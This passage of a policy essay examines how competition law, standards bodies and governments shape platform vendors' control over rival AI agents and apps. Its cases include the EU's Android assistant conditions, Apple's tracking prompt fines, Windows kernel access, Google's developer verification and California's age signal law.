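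*Keeping the Gate*, by contrast, criticises the decision for giving Google too much discretion. In a 2025 decision about headphones, watches and other devices that connect to iPhones, the Commission told Apple that it couldn't restrict access merely because other companies weren't Apple and therefore couldn't be trusted. The Android conditions partly restore trust as a ground for restricting access, since Google may examine whether a developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities. The paper suggests that the Commission sees agents as riskier than accessories. That would be a good reason for the change, because an agent can take actions that headphones can't, such as forwarding invoices. The paper's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because an assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and nobody can measure that until someone defines a test.

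Bologa suggests what the tests might be. Certifiers would ask each assistant to rearrange a meeting, then send it a malicious invitation, try to get it to pass data to an unapproved service, and withdraw its calendar permission partway through. Google's own assistant would take the same tests. Approval would then depend on results that a rejected developer could dispute, rather than on a judgement about the developer's character.

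Before the final decision, EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, made another proposal in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026). Every app would get ordinary access, but deep access to the system would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product security law. The advantage is that Google wouldn't write the conditions. The problem is timing, because Kleidermacher and Liderman note that the existing European standard for securing AI is too general to cover the risks specific to agents.

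Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision (Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26). An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, so the February deadline still stands. These cases can take many years. In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Google Android* that Google had lost its final appeal against a fine of about €4.1 billion for the conditions it had attached to Android apps. The Commission's original decision dates from 2018.

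Apple responded to the same law by announcing in June 2026 that it wouldn't launch Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. A Commission official said Apple "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday", as MLex reported, and called the security objections a "non-argument" because the DMA already allows necessary protections. That is too dismissive, since Google and the Commission disagree about which protections are necessary. But Apple's decision leaves European iPhone users with neither its new assistant nor a rival with the same access, and the Commission can't easily change that.

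### What regulators objected to in Apple's tracking prompt

European authorities have already ruled on a privacy measure that a platform vendor imposed on its competitors. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency (ATT), the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the design neither necessary nor proportionate.

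Its reasons concerned the details of how Apple asked for consent. Apple's prompt didn't collect consent in the form that data protection law requires, so publishers had to show a second prompt of their own. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. Apple didn't ask for consent to personalised ads in its own apps until iOS 15, and then it asked only once. Small publishers suffered most because they depend heavily on other companies' data to sell ads.

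Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98.6 million. It said Apple could have protected privacy equally well by letting developers obtain consent in a single step.

In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, Germany's Federal Cartel Office counted up to four consecutive consent dialogs for other companies' apps and at most two for Apple's. It objected to wording that it thought steered people towards accepting Apple's data use and refusing other companies'. It was also concerned that Apple's definition of tracking leaves out Apple's combining of data from its own App Store, accounts and devices. Apple offered more neutral and more similar prompts, and in December 2025 the office was asking publishers and advertisers for their views on the offer.

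None of these authorities objected to asking users about tracking. A single, neutrally worded prompt would still have let iOS withhold the advertising identifier when a user refused. Apple nevertheless warned in 2025 that the pressure might force it to withdraw ATT in Europe.

Rules for agents could go wrong in the same ways. A vendor might define an agent as another company's software that controls apps, which would exempt its own assistant without an explicit exemption. It might also ask one question before its own assistant opens Maria's calendar and four before a rival's assistant does.

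### Security firms and the Windows kernel

Microsoft has had a version of this dispute for twenty years. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that runs there can observe and change almost everything on the machine. Antivirus companies ran code in the kernel to catch malware that hides from ordinary programs. But a mistake in kernel code can crash the whole computer, which a mistake in an ordinary program usually does not.

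In the mid-2000s, Microsoft began blocking other companies from modifying the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows. The antivirus companies Symantec and McAfee objected, partly because Microsoft was starting to sell its own security software. After the European Commission also raised concerns, Microsoft agreed in 2006 to build official interfaces for the antivirus companies. In a wider undertaking to the Commission in December 2009, it promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and make them available to rival products.

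On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which runs partly in the kernel. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's undertaking to the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off macOS. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law and had never raised the problem with the Commission.

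The Commission had the better argument, because the 2009 undertaking requires equal access, which Microsoft can provide by moving all security software, including its own Defender, out of the kernel. Apple had done something similar in 2019, when it gave security companies a new interface outside the kernel and started phasing out the old method. This was easier for Apple because it had almost no security business.

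Microsoft has since taken that route. It met with security companies in September 2024, and in July 2025 it began giving some of them a private preview of tools for running their products outside the kernel. But ESET wanted kernel access to remain an option, and Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, warned regulators about a world in which only Microsoft could provide effective security.

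Microsoft could apply the same approach to agents if it ever stopped ordinary Windows programs from operating one another. It would have a strong defence if it applied the restriction to Copilot on the same day. *Innovation or Infringement* (Davies, 2026) makes the related point that dominant companies that build AI into their platforms can stay within competition law by letting rivals' AI services interoperate.

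### How American courts treat security

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA, so a rival usually has to show that a vendor's rule is an unlawful restraint or an abuse of monopoly power. Courts generally proceed in steps:

1. The rival shows that the rule substantially harms competition in a defined market.
2. The vendor gives a legitimate reason for the rule, such as security.
3. The rival shows that a less restrictive rule would achieve the same thing.
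4. If the rival can't, some courts still weigh the harm against the benefit.

Epic Games, which sued Apple in 2020 for banning other app stores from the iPhone, failed at the third step. The trial judge and, in 2023, the Ninth Circuit accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for the ban, partly because they help the iPhone compete with Android by giving buyers the choice of a closed phone. Epic argued that Apple could scan apps for malware and let people install them from anywhere, as it does on the Mac, but the courts weren't persuaded that this would protect users nearly as well as Apple's human reviewers.

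American law differs from European law mostly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the DMA, Google has to justify a restriction on rival assistants. In an American case, the maker of a rival assistant would have to show, without the vendor's data on attacks, that a milder restriction works about as well.

That burden can shift after a vendor loses in court. After a jury found in 2023 that Google had illegally monopolised Android app distribution, the judge ordered Google to carry rival app stores. He let Google screen them for safety but required it to prove, if challenged, that its requirements were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, which is close to the European test. Epic and Google later proposed a settlement that would change parts of the order.

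Epic won one claim against Apple, under California law, and the judge ordered Apple to let developers tell users about other ways to pay. Apple responded by charging a 27% commission on those purchases and showing users a full-screen warning before they left the app. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. She relied heavily on internal documents, including messages in which employees chose wording for the warning because it sounded scary. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December but allowed Apple to seek some commission.

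No such order covers the Mac, so Apple is free to write alarming warnings there. But the ruling shows that if a rival ever challenged the 14 steps, a court would want to read Apple's emails about them. It would help Apple if employees had written that testers hadn't understood what Full Disk Access exposes, but hurt it badly if they had listed the expected fall in ChatGPT installations as a benefit.

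The Justice Department's case against Apple could test the security defence more directly. The department sued in March 2024, accusing Apple of holding back products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as rival digital wallets and "super apps" that contain many small programs. It argues that Apple invokes privacy and security selectively, to suit its business. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. The complaint doesn't concern AI agents, but they could also make leaving easier. If Maria's agent knows her habits and works the same on any phone, she has less reason to stay with Apple.

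The Google search case affects agents mainly through distribution. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he decided not to make Google sell Chrome, which OpenAI and Perplexity had both wanted to buy. He barred Google from making exclusive deals for Search, Chrome and its AI assistants, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default, but it has to renegotiate those deals every year. Both sides have appealed.

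Under the ruling, a phone maker can install a rival assistant beside Gemini without breaking its contract with Google. The ruling doesn't stop Google from giving its own agent better access inside Chrome, because the case was about how Google distributed its products. Google, which would have the most influence over a rule for browser agents, still owns both Chrome and one of the agents.

### When vendors agree on a common rule

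Browser makers removed Flash together on a timetable its owner had agreed to, so the plan didn't shut out an unwilling competitor. Joint action on agents would carry more legal risk. If Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly blocked agents without approved credentials, some of those agents would belong to their competitors, who could call it a boycott.

A 1961 Supreme Court case about gas heaters involved a similar problem. Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer, couldn't get a seal of approval from the American Gas Association, whose members included gas companies and rival manufacturers. Radiant Burners claimed that the tests were not objective and that gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The Court held that this could be an illegal boycott, even though the manufacturer was too small for its exclusion to matter much to the public. Later courts have been more lenient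 towards industry standards, but they still consider whether competitors control the test and whether a company can do business without passing it.

Vendors can also break competition law by agreeing to limit their safeguards. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Platform vendors would be doing something similar if they agreed on a standard audit log and also promised not to offer a better one.

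American law doesn't forbid companies from adopting similar rules if each decides for itself. It also gives some protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in their work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a joint standard is normally acceptable if anyone can help set it, the process is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms and nobody has to comply with it. The last condition is awkward here, because a compulsory rule is what would make agents identify themselves.

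The way browser vendors handle certificates is a workable model for agents. They discuss technical requirements with certificate authorities in an open forum, but each vendor decides separately which authorities to trust. Similarly, a standards body could define how agents sign requests, and Apple, Google and Microsoft could each decide whether and when to require a signature. This would be slower, and a developer could avoid the requirement for a while by using the product of the last vendor to adopt it. But the companies could show that none of them had voted on whether a competitor's agent could run.

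### Telling a defensible rule from a pretext

A vendor nearly always has both a security reason and a commercial reason for restricting a rival, so looking for a single motive isn't much use. These cases suggest better questions, most of which an outsider can answer.

| Question | Where it mattered | Apple's Mac warnings | Google's Android conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the vendor's own products follow the rule? | ATT, Windows kernel | No, Siri skips them | They must |
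| Has the vendor shown a real harm? | The DMA test | Yes, people misunderstood what they were granting | Yes for agents in general, but not for each condition |
| Would something milder work as well? | Epic v. Apple, ATT in Italy | Partly adopted, through access to chosen folders | Unknown until Google publishes the conditions |
| Can rivals still offer the product? | Windows kernel | Yes, with more steps | Yes, if certified or if the user opts out |
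| Can an outsider check or overturn a refusal? | Apple's 2025 DMA decision | Not for entitlements | Partly, through certifiers and appeals |
| What did staff write while designing it? | Apple's contempt ruling | Not public | Not public |

The first question deserves the most weight. It is easy to check, and a vendor that has to follow its own rule has a reason to keep it tolerable. It isn't enough on its own, because a vendor can choose conditions it already meets. For example, Google could require every assistant's maker to run a large security team around the clock. Google would easily meet that condition for Gemini, but a ten-person start-up would fail even if its assistant resisted every malicious invitation. The question about milder measures helps identify this problem, since the certifier could test the assistant instead of considering the size of the team.

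By these standards, Apple's Mac changes are mostly defensible. They address a real harm, other companies' agents can still get access, and the choice of folders is an improvement for anyone who wants to use ChatGPT without giving it everything. The one serious flaw is Siri's exemption, which will matter much more once Apple sells an agent that can run commands and control other apps. Apple could fix this by listing its own agent in the same settings and letting Maria limit it to the same folders. Prompts would make Apple's agent less convenient, and if Apple found 14 steps too many for its own customers, it would have a good reason to shorten the process for everyone.

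## Capture by vendors, standards bodies and governments

If Apple showed the same warnings for its own agent as for everyone else's, competition authorities would have little reason to object, but the rule could still be bad for Maria. Competition law protects her mostly by protecting Apple's rivals, so it does little about a rule that suits every large vendor or one that a government asked for.

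Capture occurs when a rule-making process serves the interests of a company or government instead of the public's. This could happen to rules for agents in three ways. Vendors may write the rules themselves, governments may take over a control that vendors built for another purpose, and regulators may depend so heavily on vendors' knowledge that they can't overrule the vendors.

### Who decides what becomes a standard

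Standards bodies publish the technical rules that let different companies' products work together. A standards body's voting rules matter less than the decisions of the companies that implement its standards.

| Body | What it sets | Who formally decides | Who can make a rule stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Many web standards | Members, with one vote per organisation | Browser vendors |
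| WHATWG | HTML | Editors, under a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla | The same four companies |
| CA/Browser Forum | Rules for website certificates | Two-thirds of the voting certificate authorities (CAs) and a majority of the voting browser vendors | Any large browser vendor |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Internet protocols, including Web Bot Auth | Chairs, who judge whether there is "rough consensus" | Websites and networks such as Cloudflare |
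| Agentic AI Foundation | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | The protocol's maintainers | Makers of popular agents and connectors |

In 2017, W3C members voted on Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard for copy-protected video. The EFF, a digital rights group, wanted companies to promise first that they wouldn't sue security researchers who examined the technology. The EFF lost by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and resigned from the W3C. Winning might not have changed much, because the major browsers already supported the technology.

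The CA/Browser Forum gives a clearer example. In 2019, the browser vendors all voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, but about two-thirds of the CAs that voted were against it, so the proposal failed. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lasting certificates anyway, and the CAs had to comply. When Apple proposed the 47-day limit in 2025, no CA voted against it. Automation had made short lifetimes easier by then, but the CAs also knew that Apple could impose the limit without them.

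Apple's decision was good for the public, since a stolen key is less dangerous if its certificate expires soon. Some CAs also had a commercial reason to object. So overriding a vote isn't necessarily capture, but Apple could have overridden a well-founded objection just as easily.

The bodies that write standards for agents are formally more open. Anyone can join an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, but drafting a standard takes months of paid work. Engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote the first drafts of Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare will also be one of the largest companies checking its signatures. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the foundation's leading members. These companies know the subject best, but people like Maria, and the supplier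 whose emails her agent reads, have no comparable place in either body.

### Android developer verification

In August 2025, Google announced that it would register Android developers worldwide, a decision it made without going through a standards body. It said people would be able to install an app on a certified Android phone, meaning one that comes with Google's own apps, only if a verified developer had registered it. The rule also covers apps that Google doesn't distribute. It is the closest existing precedent for a compulsory register of agent makers, and it will apply to agents that are Android apps.

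According to the Google's *Android developer verification* guide, a developer has to do three things:

1. Prove who they are, as a person or an organisation.
2. Register the package name of each app, which is its unique identifier.
3. Upload a copy of the app signed with their secret key. This proves that they control the key without giving it to Google.

Android developer verification requires government identification and a $25 fee, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Biometric Update's *Google tries to calm backlash over Android developer verification* reports that Google verifies details including the developer's legal name and address.

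*Developer Verification* (Johnson, 2026), written for users of LineageOS, a free version of Android, explains that a separate Google app checks the developer's registered signing identity whenever someone installs an app. Android treats this Google app as the gatekeeper, but LineageOS comes without Google's apps, so its makers can leave it out. Owners of ordinary phones had no such choice, because Google installed the new service automatically on most Android devices from June, according to its *Android developer verification* (2026).

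### Google's fraud argument

Forsythe (2025), in *Android developer verification*, describes a common scam in Southeast Asia. A caller says that the victim's bank account is in danger and tells her to install a "verification app" and ignore Android's warnings. The app reads her notifications, including the codes her bank sends, which lets the scammer empty the account. Google can block the app, but the scammer can immediately release another under a new name. If every developer had to show identification, each new attempt would require a new identity.

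Google executive Suzanne Frey compares the rule to an airport identity check without a bag search. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from Google Play. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand supported the rule. The banks' support deserves some weight because they deal with fraud involving malicious apps every day.

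The argument is reasonable, but the published evidence for it is thin. The malware figure shows that apps from outside the store are riskier, but not how much of that risk comes from anonymity, since Google Play also scans and reviews apps. Google has verified developers on Google Play since 2023, so it could compare repeat offences before and after. Frey writes that verification helped there but gives no numbers. Criminals can also use stolen or rented identities, which would make the scam more expensive without ending it.

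### The objections

In February 2026, a group of organisations published an open letter against the plan (reproduced in Nextcloud, 2026). It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* reported 56 signatories from 19 countries, including EFF and the Tor Project. They object that Google is extending its authority to websites and app stores where it has no role, and that it will be able to disable any app on nearly every Android phone. A developer who loses a Google account could lose every normal way of distributing apps. Volunteers, people in countries under sanctions and activists whose work is illegal at home may be unable or afraid to register. Google would also learn what its competitors are developing.

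The letter's weakest claim is that Android's existing protections are enough. Those protections rely heavily on warnings, and the scam Forsythe describes works because the caller persuades the victim to ignore them. The letter's objection to a single registrar is much stronger. Google could have let several independent organisations verify developers, much as browsers accept certificates from about a hundred certificate authorities, and its fraud argument doesn't explain why it didn't.

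Many of the apps on F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, come from volunteers. Android Authority reports that F-Droid complained it can't make them register or take over their apps' identifiers on their behalf. F-Droid warned that the rule would end the project, which hasn't happened so far. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid was preparing a completely rewritten version 2.0 in September. But the first phase of enforcement covers only seven large stores, and F-Droid isn't one of them, so its prediction won't be properly tested until 2027.

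The campaign also asked developers to refuse to register, hoping the programme would collapse, but it didn't. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Google's figure that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. But small apps barely affect that total, as with Google's old usage figures for Flash, and most of F-Droid's catalogue could fall within the remainder.

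### What Google conceded

The protests did change the plan. In November 2025, Google promised a way for experienced users to install unregistered apps, and Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, sets out how it works:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. She confirms that nobody is coaching her.
3. She restarts the phone and signs in again, which cuts off any call or remote connection with a scammer.
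4. She waits a day, then confirms with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. She allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

She does this once, and afterwards sees only a warning that she can tap past. The day's wait is a sensible defence against a scam that depends on panic. Keep Android Open, the campaign behind the letter, counts nine steps in the process and regards it as a deterrent that Google can tighten or remove at any time. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, mentions a poll of an Android news site's readers, who are hardly typical phone owners, in which 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. Programmers can avoid the wait by installing an app from a computer with a tool called adb.

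| Objection | Google's concession | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Users should decide what they install | The process above | A day's wait, under rules Google can change |
| Hobbyists shouldn't have to show identification | Free accounts without it, for up to 50 devices (at first 20) | A popular volunteer app exceeds the limit |
| Open-source stores can't register other people's apps | A guide, and tools that let a store register apps for a developer who agrees | Developers who refuse or can't be found |
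| Google shouldn't be the only registrar | None | Google decides who counts as verified |

Google agreed to make the rule less burdensome but kept control of the register. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec reports that it will start applying worldwide in January 2027, first to apps from the same seven stores and then, over several months, to apps from every source.

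Google's registration of apps could affect agents more than its present policy suggests. A developer can now avoid Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface by distributing the app elsewhere, and Google has said it won't review the content of apps from outside its store. If Google changed its mind, it could withdraw a banned agent's registration, and most people would then find the agent too troublesome to install from any source.

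### Governments that use the gate

EFF argues that a gate invites governments to block things they dislike, and that a database of developers invites them to demand access to it. Apple's experience in China supports the first claim. In 2017 Apple removed apps for virtual private networks, which help people get around censorship, from its Chinese store. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram on the orders of China's internet regulator. Apple's transparency report for 2022 lists 1,474 apps removed at governments' demand, including 1,435 in China, most of which were games. iPhone owners in China can't normally install apps from outside Apple's store, so ordering Apple to remove an app is almost as effective as banning it on each person's phone.

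The United States has strong legal protection for speech, but officials there have also pressed an app store to remove an app. People used the iPhone app ICEBlock to report sightings of immigration officers. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded its removal. Apple removed it the same day, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. A gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas the month before, and officials said he had searched for apps that tracked officers. Google removed similar apps but said the department hadn't contacted it.

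The safety concern may have been sincere, but no court examined it before Apple removed ICEBlock. A law banning the app would have faced an immediate First Amendment challenge, but Apple, as a private company, could remove it under its own store rules. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, had to sue federal officials afterwards.

### California's age signal

Governments can also require this gatekeeping by law. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth, but the user doesn't have to prove it. The operating system then tells apps which of four brackets the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. A developer who receives this signal is legally considered to know the user's age bracket,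 and so can't claim ignorance under laws that protect children.

The law as signed gives operating system makers until July 2027 to add the question for devices set up before 2027. Violations can cost up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional. Families often share an account, and one person may use the same profile on several devices, so Newsom asked legislators to address these cases before the law took effect.

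Using operating systems for a public purpose doesn't by itself make AB 1043 a case of capture. Legislators debated it openly, and it requires the operating system to send apps no more information than necessary. It does show why operating systems are an attractive place to regulate, since one duty on a few companies reaches nearly every app. It also shows that a rule written with those companies in mind can apply to others. As signed, the law covers anyone who develops an operating system for a general-purpose device, which on a plain reading includes volunteers who maintain a version of Linux. Several large technology companies, including Google and Meta, supported the bill, and they can absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than those volunteers can.

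An operating system that can signal to every app that a user is under 13 could also signal that an agent made a click. That would help Maria's calendar keep an accurate history, but a government could then use the same mechanism to make apps refuse clicks from agents it hadn't approved.

### The fight over Article 45

European lawmakers wanted to limit browser vendors' power over certificates. Their complaint was reasonable, because a few mostly American companies decide which European certificate authorities the world's browsers trust. The EU also has its own certificates that name the organisation behind a website, but browsers had stopped displaying such names prominently after research suggested that people didn't notice them.

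Article 45 of the EU's revised eIDAS regulation requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates and show the website owners' names they contain. In late 2023, more than 400 security researchers warned that the draft went further. It would have required browsers to trust certificate authorities (CAs) approved by any member state and barred them from imposing stricter security requirements of their own. A government that controlled one approved CA could have obtained a false certificate for any website and intercepted its visitors' connections.

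The final law, which took effect in 2024, partly addresses them. A recital, or explanatory passage, leaves browsers free to apply their own rules for encryption and for checking who controls a domain. A browser may also act against a certificate if it has "substantiated concerns" about security, but it must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its approved status, it asks the browser to end its measures.

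That procedure lets a browser act first, as browsers did within hours of learning about eMudhra's weak keys. The danger comes later, when a national authority has to judge a CA from its own country. In 2011 the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates for its own services, at first asked Mozilla to keep trusting some of them, but changed its position within days. Vendors have also protected people from governments. In 2019, when Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate that allowed their traffic to be intercepted, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it. A law that limits vendors' discretion can also make it harder for them to protect people in this way.

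### What agent rules would give a government

ICEBlock's developer said the app stored no data about its users, so removing it stopped new downloads without revealing who had used it. But if Maria's agent had to keep a log, and she asked it where immigration officers had been seen or to find a lawyer for an employee, the log would contain her question, the time and the answer. If such logs were on a company's server, police could search them for everyone who had asked something similar.

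How much a government gains depends on the design of the rule:

- A signature that names only the agent's maker, as in Web Bot Auth, tells a government which company to put pressure on.
- A permanent identifier for each user's agent would let authorities follow her across every service that recorded it.

- A full log at the maker or the platform vendor lets them obtain many people's errands with one demand.
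- A register of approved agents lets them remove an agent everywhere by having one entry deleted.

It is therefore much safer for an agent's identification to name the company than the customer. Keeping the full audit log on Maria's own device, with a digest held elsewhere, best protects her from both her agent's maker and a government. But it would slow some legitimate criminal investigations, and legislators may not accept that.

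### Regulators who need the vendor's data

A vendor can capture a regulator without any pressure or bad faith. Suppose the regulator has to decide whether a restriction on agents is necessary. The vendor has the attack records, the engineers who understand the system and the ability to run tests. The regulator may have a few specialists and a deadline, so it starts from the vendor's account, and the vendor's assumptions become part of the rule.

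The best-documented example is the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work, and the regulator's staff didn't fully understand how powerful a new piece of flight-control software had become. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Justice Department later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the regulator about that software. Regulators face the same difficulty with an operating system, which is also a complex system that its maker understands better than anyone else.

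Milder signs of this dependence appear in the cases involving platform vendors. Only Google could switch off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users, so Britain's competition regulator needed Google to run the experiment. In the EU, Google will write the first draft of the conditions that rival Android assistants must meet. The figures on Android malware and registered apps also come from Google. The ministries that praised developer verification did so a year before it started.

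None of these regulators simply accepted what it heard, which limits the argument. The British regulator had an independent trustee monitor Google, and the European Commission rejected several of Google's security objections. Outsiders can also avoid the dependence altogether when the data are public, as with certificate logs.

### Which safeguards would have helped

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
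|---|---|---|
| Public rule-making | Researchers' warnings softened Article 45 | Google changed the details of developer verification but not who runs it |
| Equal rules for the vendor's own products | Google Play developers also have to register | Google can hardly fail its own check |
| Independent certification | EU terms for Android assistants provide for it | Article 45 shows that a government may control the certifier |
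| Long notice | Android developers had 13 months to object and prepare | Apple removed ICEBlock within a day |
| Appeal | ICEBlock's developer could go to court | The app was already gone |
| Published enforcement data | Apple's report shows how many removals China demands | A removal under the store's own rules may not count as a government demand |
| Expiry dates | Unregistered apps can be allowed for only seven days | The registration rule has no end date |

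Public rule-making and long notice work best against capture by vendors, because a year's notice of a rule gives opponents time to organise. These measures did less for people who objected to Google acting as registrar, since Google could listen to everyone and still decide alone. Objectors need somebody who can overrule the vendor, such as a court or a regulator with its own data.

These two safeguards offer little protection when a government pressures a vendor informally, such as by phone. Publishing each demand, with the official's name and the legal basis, would discourage such pressure. The most useful protection is a second way to install software, outside the vendor's control. An Android owner could have installed an app like ICEBlock from its developer's website even if Google had removed it from its store. Developer verification still allows this for registered apps, but Google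 would now have the developer's name and address.

Long notice also conflicts with security. If someone finds a way to hijack a popular agent, Apple should block the agent that afternoon. An expiry date could resolve this conflict by letting the vendor act at once but ending the block after perhaps 30 days unless the vendor published its reasons and an outside body agreed. Similarly, if Google had to show after three years that fraud had fallen in Brazil and Thailand to keep a new identity rule, it would have a reason to collect evidence that others could check.

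Requiring vendors to treat all agents equally is a weaker safeguard for registration rules than for permission prompts, because the vendor runs the register. Independent certification therefore matters more for registration. It works only if there are several certifiers and no single government or vendor appoints them all.

### Open protocols and the need for an enforcer

Some people would rather take the decision away from vendors. Chaffer, a law student at McGill University, argues in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that if an agent's identity depends on a central registry, whoever runs the registry decides whether the agent can act at all. Chaffer proposes open standards called "Know Your Agent", after the checks banks make on customers. An agent would carry credentials showing its identity, whom it acts for, what that person has authorised and for how long, and would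 keep a record that others could verify.

Maria's agent could then use a credential to show any calendar service that she had authorised it to move one meeting before Friday. The credential would work on a Mac, a Windows PC or a remote machine, and Apple couldn't cancel it because Apple hadn't issued it. Chaffer would still let each service decide where agents may go, and accepts that an agent with perfect credentials is useless if services refuse to deal with it.

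The usual reply is that companies ignore a protocol when nobody enforces it. The Do Not Track signal let a browser ask websites not to track its user. Major browsers offered it from about 2011, but websites didn't have to obey, and most didn't. The W3C closed the signal's working group in 2019, and Apple removed the signal from Safari. Chaffer's example of a self-governing protocol, Bitcoin, doesn't answer this objection. Bitcoin's participants can reject an invalid payment because the payment exists only in their shared records. Maria's meeting, however, is in a company's calendar, and that company has to choose to check the credential.

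A vendor can enforce a standard it doesn't own. Certificate Transparency is an open standard, and certificate authorities adopted it fully once Chrome refused certificates without receipts from public logs. Governments can enforce standards too. Global Privacy Control is technically much like Do Not Track, but California requires businesses to honour it as a request not to sell personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring these requests.

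Open protocols and vendor rules are therefore less opposed than Chaffer suggests. A standard that no vendor owns could define the credentials, and several vendors, websites and payment firms could each decide whether to require them. If one company refused an agent, its maker could then turn to another, and a government would have to put pressure on several companies instead of one. The benefit shrinks when one enforcer is much bigger than the rest. Other browsers still trusted Entrust on the day Google announced its decision, but Entrust sold its public certificate business within a year.
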